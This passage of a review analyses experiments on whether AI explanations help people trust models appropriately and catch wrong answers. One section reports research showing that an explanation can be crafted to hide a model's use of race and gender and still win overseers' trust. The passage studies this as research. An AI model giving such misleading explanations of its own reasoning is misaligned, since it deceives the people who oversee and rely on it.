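Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies they had not learned to tell apart. The doctors may also have taken faithfulness into account on the X-rays, where the 0.82 rise would have been significant in a single test but was not after correction for 36 tests.

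### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation can agree with everything its readers believe because it leaves out what they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with a model that predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 details about a defendant such a model should use. The students unanimously wanted to exclude race and gender, and the details they most wanted to include were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

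Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% trusted it, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. Trust was 70% among those whose explanation left out race and gender, and 88% among those whose explanation left them out and included jail terms and missed court dates. With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be.

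All three explanations matched the model's outputs in at least 97% of cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a perfect match can hide what a model uses. Suppose that x₁ is a permitted item of information, x₂ is a forbidden one, and the two always have the same value in the data:

model: output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0

The explanation matches every output but gives the wrong cause for them. The match is less exact in real data, but details such as a person's postcode can often serve as a proxy for race. Rudin raised the reverse case in criticising ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, arguing that a model that used race might imitate a system that did not.

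The law students' judgments were also odd in a way that Lakkaraju and Bastani do not discuss. The most trusted explanation was a set of rules that agreed with the model on 98.2% of defendants. If the students disliked the model because of who would end up in jail, they had almost as much reason to dislike those rules. They seem to have reacted to whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and their written comments support this.

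Omissions are hard to spot in written reasoning too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and introduced one kind of error into the rest.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
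|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When an explanation left out a step, 39.4% of people reported an error. Even that figure may overstate how many noticed the omission, since 15.5% reported an error when there was none. Readers can find a contradiction on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Six AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions.

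People who reported a planted error gave the model an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Noticing the error may have caused the distrust, or people who already distrusted the model may have been more likely to notice it. Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who disliked a verdict may have searched harder for mistakes.

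Park and colleagues also varied the tone. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These figures appear to include the reasoning without planted errors, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms. Reported trust barely changed, at 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording and 2.56 for hedged wording, so measuring trust alone would have missed the difference between confident and neutral wording.

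### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had more than 200 people judge right answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with persuasive ones. In about 65% of judgments, participants said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones (an average of 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones).

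That near-tie is the study's main finding, but it overstates how gullible people were. The two averages exclude judgments in which people said they relied on their own knowledge, which is probably what someone who knew an answer was wrong would have said. In those judgments, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all judgments, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones.

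Difficulty made a large difference. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. By subject, wrong answers lost about a point of trust in mathematics and logic but gained 0.34 in biology and medicine. Persuasive explanations therefore seem to work best when readers cannot check the answer themselves, which is also when they are most likely to ask an AI model for help.

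### Understanding that nobody has tested

Designers often hope a better display will help people understand a model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half then saw a colourful chart that used the model's internal activity to predict how empathetic, honest or flattering the chatbot would be.

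People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. After using their chatbot, they also reported more trust in it than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13). But they felt no better able to predict its unintended behaviour, and they did not revise their instructions more often or end up with different chatbots. The evidence that the chart increased trust is weak, because the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups.

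Karny and colleagues tested whether people could predict the chatbot's traits, but only before anyone saw the chart. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, usually expecting more of the good traits, such as honesty, than the model's internal activity indicated. The researchers didn't repeat the test afterwards, so the study can't rule out that the chart might have improved people's predictions without their realising it. The study shows that people can value and trust a view inside a model without feeling better able to predict what it will do.

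Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, found that captions written by a language model made people feel they better understood the model being explained. All 128 participants saw seven charts of the kind researchers use to explain models, such as LIME's output for a patient at risk of a heart attack, both with and without captions. On five-point scales, captions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding.

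The captions may have taught people something, since the charts are hard to read. But participants never had to answer a question about a chart or predict an output, and Truss and colleagues accept that the captions may have created an illusion of understanding. Two details make that more likely. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although they had several more paragraphs to read. Some captions also included good news about the model. The caption for a chart that helped inspectors find faulty circuit boards mentioned that such charts had raised their accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People can't learn how a model works from its success rate, yet that chart showed the largest gain in perceived understanding.

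Neither experiment shows that people felt they understood more while their ability to predict the model stayed the same. The best evidence for a gap between felt and actual understanding is still the work on zips and can openers, where people had to give the explanation they believed they had.

### When bogus reasons fail to persuade

Spillner and colleagues tested whether made-up explanations would persuade people, and found little evidence that they did. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI model that was right only half the time. Half the participants also read explanations unrelated to the predictions. The researchers had picked a random line from each song's lyrics and asked ChatGPT to write an explanation that treated the line as decisive.

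Of the 40 people who read the bogus explanations, 7 ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. More of the people who read explanations also thought it very unlikely that the AI would pick the next winner. Yet they reported slightly more trust in it on a questionnaire. Their median score was −0.22, compared with −0.55 for the other group, on a scale from −2 to 2.

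The difference in switching was not statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. By chance, the group with explanations had done better before seeing any AI output (70% correct against 63%), so they had less reason to switch. Everyone had committed to an answer first, which may have made them less willing to change it. The results are therefore poor evidence that bogus explanations put people off, but they suggest that an explanation can seem plausible without changing anyone's mind, particularly on a subject where people trust their own taste.

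The participants were not especially good at spotting the fakes. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery even though the AI supposedly had only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country, and nobody remarked on this.

### When coherence is a reasonable cue

Listeners have good reason to believe a coherent explanation more than an incoherent one when bad reasoning tends to produce incoherent explanations, especially if they can check some of the details. For example, a witness who invents a story has to keep many details consistent, and a student who guesses the answer to a mathematics problem will struggle to write out steps that lead to it.

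The results from Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a reader learns by finding no error in a model's reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 84.5% of people reported no error, compared with 31.0% when it contained a contradiction and 60.6% when it was missing a step. Finding no error is thus 2.7 times as likely with sound reasoning as with contradictory reasoning (84.5 ÷ 31.0), so a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should become about 73% confident that the reasoning is sound. When the alternative is a missing step, the ratio is only 1.4 (84.5 ÷ 60.6), and her confidence should rise to only about 58%. In both cases, she would still not know whether the reasoning had produced the model's output, because the figures only concern whether it holds together as an argument.

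A fluent language model can bring the ratio close to 1, because it can write a coherent explanation for any answer. Spillner and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each song would win and why it would lose. Participants saw only the explanation that matched the AI's prediction.

Keeping many explanations consistent with one another is harder than making each one sound sensible. One participant in the Eurovision experiment noticed that the explanations were individually plausible but contradicted each other. The participant could see this only by comparing several explanations, whereas a doctor usually reads only one for a given patient.

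## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An explanation that usually persuades people could be useful if it persuaded them less often when the model was wrong. Many early experiments could not test this, because the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight of them. In one, people distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

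Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. On each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases, usually chosen by LIME. For LSAT questions, they were short arguments adapted from a study guide. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group passed a screening test and finished the task.

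On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people scored 88%. No explanation on any task led to significantly better scores than showing the answer and confidence alone. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw explanations of the AI's answer accepted more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and their overall scores changed little.

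Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after a few obvious mistakes, people relied on the AI less, however convincing its explanations were.

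### The pooled results

Later experiments mostly agree that explanations add little to the AI's answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people sorted cases into categories. The explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases. To combine different tasks, Haag used a standardised difference:

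standardised difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

People who had the AI's answers and explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no AI help (about 4,589 participants), but that figure combines the benefit of the answers with the benefit of the explanations. When both groups had the AI's answers, the group that also had explanations scored 0.09 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations would add slightly less than one percentage point.

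Even this estimate of the gain may be too high. Haag rated the experiments for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). The gain did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

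Explanations may matter more in a few settings than they do on average. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between experiments, and the average barely changed when Haag removed them. A small gain in overall accuracy also does not mean that people caught more mistakes, since the gain could come entirely from people accepting more right answers.

Research on trust is even less informative about whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring that figure suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They did not measure whether the trust was deserved. An experiment in which explanations made people trust a terrible model would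 therefore strengthen the correlation, while the husky study, in which explanations rightly made students suspicious, would weaken it.

### Explanations written by language models

Most of the experiments behind these averages used highlighted words, scores or charts as explanations. Language models can instead explain their answers in fluent prose, which might make their errors easier to see or their wrong answers more convincing.

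In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 320 people one of two prediction tasks. Half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course, and half whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three-quarters also read an explanation from the model, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

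The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .44), but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The extremely persuasive style raised acceptance less, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong. They had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

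Palod and colleagues tested a wider range of explanations, using exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that participants probably could not solve. The two groups described earlier saw either an answer alone or an answer with an argument for it. Other groups saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
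|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. These figures support that claim only for one-sided arguments. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers.

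Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without help. If they are right, the explanations must have given participants some useful information.

People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had generated the arguments to support answers it had not produced. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged a larger share of answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%).

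A confusing trace may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. The published percentages imply that about 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful traces.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers and showed the lowest false trust. But the group who saw reasoning traces made just as many correct judgments overall (60.4% in both groups). Each group had 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven answers out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

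Bansal and colleagues had already tried a similar idea, showing some participants explanations for the AI's two most likely answers. In a beer review, for example, the most positive words might be highlighted in one colour and the most negative in another. A reader who sees only an enthusiastic opening sentence highlighted may stop there and miss harsh criticism at the end. In a pilot with 50 people per group, showing both explanations reduced the tendency to accept wrong advice.

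In the main experiment, however, showing both sides did not make people significantly more accurate than showing one. The researchers also tested a version that argued for the second answer only when the AI was less confident than usual. For reviews, the less confident half of cases included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often in that half, but their overall accuracy still did not rise significantly.

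Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Readers may become suspicious of an answer without being able to work out the right one, especially when there are several options. They also have to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes, for which the adaptive explanations gave no counter-argument. Two-sided explanations are a reasonable way to discourage automatic agreement, but neither experiment gives strong evidence that they lead to better decisions.

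### Sources, contradictions and evidence

An outside source lets readers check the answer for themselves, but they still have to take a counter-argument from the same model on trust.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw eight replies from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. The replies came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

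| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The final column averages people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. People often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answer often seemed more likely. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, so they increased overreliance while slightly improving decisions overall. Sources were better on both counts, with people accepting more right answers and ten points fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction in overreliance.

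It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from reading the sources, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source and 24.2% when they didn't. But they chose when to click, and may have done so when they were already suspicious. Some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. That impression did little harm in this experiment because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but it could be dangerous with a system that cites bad sources.

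Some explanations contained evidence against the answers they supported. In one reply, the model said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers could use rough division to see that the true share is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so people may have accepted fewer of those answers because the questions were easier.

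The evidence was much easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment that compared people's stated trust with their behaviour. All 208 participants could open two documents using buttons on the same screen as the claim and the AI's verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

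When people had access to the evidence, explanations made no significant difference to how much they relied on the AI. When the AI was wrong, people used its verdict 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty. Only 55% to 57% of people with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. People seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the evidence, without becoming noticeably worse at judging the AI.

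All participants had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot measure how much the evidence improved their decisions. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so someone who declined a wrong verdict avoided a mistake but did not necessarily find the right answer.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The same kind of help can also have different results on different tasks. Cohen and colleagues compared visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, with LSAT questions. In their first puzzle experiment, which had 27 participants, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so the explanations didn't help them catch its mistakes.

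A second experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The other four saw the AI's answers, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each option. Four of the ten AI answers were wrong, so each of these four groups saw 80 wrong answers in total. People who read explanations recovered from 13 of the 80 errors (16.2%), while those who saw probabilities recovered from 30 (37.5%). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

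The comparison between the two groups also calls for caution because they were trying to catch different mistakes by different models, and one set may have been easier to catch. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the probabilities came from a network trained specifically on these puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would always be right on six of them.

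The results for LSAT questions were almost the reverse. Among 80 people in four groups, those who read the AI's explanations had the highest accuracy (72.5%) and error recovery (47.5%), ahead of those who read expert explanations or saw the AI's probabilities. They also beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. These figures imply that they got about 89% of the questions right when the AI was right, so they did not catch errors simply by rejecting more advice. The groups were again small, and the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which may be a misprint.

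Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments, but that readers have to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes. The model's probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because it often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

The instructions to the model may also have mattered. For LSAT questions, the researchers asked it to write a sentence or two about how each of the four options related to the argument. A reader could compare these comments with the question and notice that a rejected option fitted better. The expert explanations, from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, included a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong. An analysis of all the options may help readers spot a mistake more than a good case for the wrong one does. The experiment did not test this, but it might help explain why AI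 explanations worked here when expert ones had not worked for Bansal and colleagues.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. That would help explain these results. On this view, a faithful account of the model's reasoning won't help a doctor avoid a mistake unless it also helps her find out what is wrong with the patient.

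Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes the least effort, so people will often do that unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences. An explanation that takes as much work to check as the original task doesn't change this. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, but those figures are about as hard to judge as the total.

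Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in many earlier studies. In hard mazes, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for answering correctly. In a final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

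This is stronger support than the other studies offer, because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and predicted the results beforehand. However, a maze is an unusually favourable case, because people can check a route by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. Few medical or legal decisions have such a clear test.

The account also needs an addition to explain why explanations sometimes increase overreliance. If checking costs the same as before, people should accept wrong answers about as often as before, and no more. But a plausible explanation can also make a mistake seem less likely. A simplified rule includes both effects, assuming that a check always reveals a mistake:

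check if (believed chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake) > effort of checking

An explanation can make an error easier to find and also stop someone looking for it. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is wrong, and a mistake would cost her £10. Checking is then worth up to £3 to her. She would give up £2 to avoid the effort of checking, so she checks. An explanation halves that figure to £1, but it also convinces her that the chance of a mistake is only 5%. Checking is now worth only 50p to her, so she accepts the answer without checking.

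### How well the account fits

The account fits the earlier results fairly well. A beer review takes about 17 seconds to read and judge, so highlighted words save little work, and a reader who relies on the highlights may skip the sentence that matters. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people could not check the predictions about students. A paragraph about a student's study habits and absences repeats details the reader can already see, and those details don't establish whether the student passed. As the account predicts, the explanations in that experiment changed how often people agreed with the AI but not how often they were right.

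The reverse happened where checking was easy. Readers could test the claim about Brazil with one division, and they could compare a comment on an LSAT option with the text of the question. The effort needed to reach evidence may also explain why people used sources so differently across studies. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people had to visit another website to read a source, and they opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the replies that had them. The fact-checking study put documents on the same screen, and almost everyone read some of them. The tasks and instructions also differed, so convenience is probably only part of the reason.

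Palod and colleagues' results on exam problems fit Fok's account less well. When people said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of their judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning trace. These people were poorly placed to check the mathematics, and a long trace is hard to read, but they may have noticed signs of confusion in it without following the argument. If so, an explanation can help people judge an answer without letting them verify it, contrary to the strict version of Fok's account. However, this comparison covers only some of the judgments from two groups of 25.

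The 457 clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), mentioned earlier, diagnosed hospital patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant.

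Clinicians should easily spot a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray, so if only ease of checking mattered, we would expect heatmaps to help more. The doctors in the study by Han and colleagues readily marked down models whose heatmaps were in the wrong place, but the researchers had asked them to rate the models. Clinicians who are trying to diagnose a patient may not consider what a strange heatmap implies about the AI. Even if they do, they learn only that the model is unreliable and still have to make the diagnosis themselves.

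Researchers could make the account fit any result by deciding afterwards whether an answer was easy to check. To avoid this, they could measure how long people take to verify answers with and without each explanation, and then predict which explanations will reduce overreliance. Of the studies described here, only the maze experiments did this.

Fok argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, a doctor cannot look up whether a patient will develop heart disease in five years' time. If she has good reason to think that the model is right more often than she is, accepting its answer may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok therefore distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Counting how often people in an experiment accept wrong answers measures only the outcome, so it can make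 a sensible strategy look like gullibility.

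## How trust changes when people can test the model

Most people in the experiments described so far could only read an explanation and decide whether to believe it. Some systems also let users test the model, which ought to help if explanations are useful mainly when people can check them. The doctor with the 68-year-old patient might change his age in the record and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the model first works out intermediate findings, such as whether the heart trace is abnormal, she might do the same by correcting one of them. She might also learn later whether the patient really had heart disease. She can learn how the model behaves by changing inputs or findings, but she needs to know the outcomes to judge how often it is right.

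### Changing the input

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people a control panel for testing a model. In one task, participants predicted whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and in another, whether defendants would reoffend within two years. With the panel, they could change a defendant's age, race or criminal record and see the model's new prediction. In the third task, they guessed people's professions from short biographies and could use the panel to delete words. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. Some groups used the panel, others saw only coloured highlights on the details that counted for or against the prediction, and one group worked without AI.

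On all three tasks, people with the panel were no more accurate than people with the highlights, and they accepted wrong predictions about as often. On the two tasks about defendants, however, they were more likely to say the AI's help was useful.

The panel may also have changed what people paid attention to. For one set of defendants, people who had used it were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their own decisions, and less likely to name earlier convictions. For the other set, they named race and sex more often and the severity of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce existing biases. But race was among the three details most strongly correlated with reoffending in the second set, so some people may have picked up a real pattern.

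Two features of the experiment made it hard for the panel to help. The models were simple weighted sums, so the highlights already showed much of what people could learn by changing the details. People also couldn't learn what the actual defendant would do by seeing the model's prediction for an older one.

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which used a model that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of similar photographs from its training data. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the model's answers, half of which were wrong. For some decisions, they saw a fixed explanation. For others, they could also choose which patches the model used and see its new answer.

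People's accuracy was 72.7% with fixed explanations and 73.6% with interactive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 60.1% with fixed explanations and 59.4% with interactive ones. The results with interactive explanations depended on whether the model's answer changed when people chose different patches.

| After people chose new patches, the model | First answer right: people judged it correctly | First answer wrong: people judged it correctly |
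|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 90.8% | 52.6% |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Changed to the right answer | – | 65.4% |

People seem to have treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was right. They had some reason to, because the published averages imply that roughly three-quarters of right answers stayed the same, while only 28% to 47% of wrong ones did. But a model can make the same mistake however someone adjusts the input, and people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that didn't change. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that redirecting the model could add little because the birds were usually centred and easy to see.

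A conversation might be easier to use than a panel, since people can ask for the test they want in ordinary language, but in one study it produced limited gains in understanding and trust. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applicants, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and explanations. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversation, where they could ask what the model would predict if an applicant's details were different. Both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, and overreliance was worse when a language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect that exploring the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

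### Correcting an intermediate concept

Some models first estimate whether features that people have names for, called concepts, are present, and then use those estimates to choose an answer. A skin model might first detect scaling or a raised patch and then decide whether the patient has cancer. If a dermatologist thinks the model has missed the scaling, she can correct that concept and get a new diagnosis. In earlier computer simulations, models gave more accurate answers after researchers replaced mistaken concept estimates with the correct ones.

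*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could produce the same improvement. Twelve doctors with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images with the help of a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. The doctors could change each concept with a slider. Seven did so at least once, and together they changed concepts on about 32 of the 120 images.

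| | Images with no concept changed | Images with a concept changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreed with the model's first answer | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| Expert agreed with its final answer | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| Expert agreed with any answer it gave | 81.8% | 78.1% |

Furby and colleagues conclude that experts trusted the model too much when they didn't change any concepts, because their rate of agreement with it was about 12 points higher than its accuracy. When experts changed a concept, their agreement with the model's first answer was close to its accuracy, and the paper reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points after the change.

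These figures are weak evidence that correcting concepts calibrates trust. All twelve experts could make corrections whenever they chose, so they may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis. The 13-point rise counts agreement with any answer the model gave along the way, but experts agreed with its final answer no more often than with its first. Experts could also agree with the model about as often as it is right while still accepting its mistakes. If it gets seven of ten answers right, an expert could accept seven answers that include all three wrong ones. The experts who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%.

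Only 14 of the 93 slider movements changed the model's diagnosis. The concepts usually became more accurate, but the diagnoses mostly did not. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from the experts. If a dermatologist corrects the feature she considers decisive and the diagnosis stays the same, she can learn that the model is probably not using that feature as she would.

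The second study asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play the card game Blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand. One version of the model was right about 99% of the time and a weaker version about 81%. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did. On the roughly 60 moves where they did, they agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7% of the time and with its last 83.3% of the time.

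More agreement did not bring a statistically significant gain in accuracy, which Furby and colleagues read as a sign of overtrust. The evidence is indirect because they did not report how often players accepted wrong recommendations. Following a model that is right 99% of the time is also usually wise. Players who saw the concepts but could not change them played significantly better than players who saw only the recommendations, so much of the benefit may come from seeing what the model has detected.

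### Seeing whether the answers were right

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with feedback about results. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would go on a second date. Participants first made predictions alone, then revised them after seeing the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw a chart of the details that influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revised prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

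To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) ÷ (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Suppose someone thinks a second date is 40% likely and the AI predicts 80%. If she changes her answer to 60%, she has moved halfway to the AI's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. An answer of 90% goes past the prediction and gives a weight of 1.25, while an answer of 30% moves away from it and gives −0.25.

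Seeing outcomes increased people's reliance on advice, measured as weight of advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller and less reliable effects. But decisions improved only modestly with greater reliance. Outcome feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of chart significantly affected accuracy.

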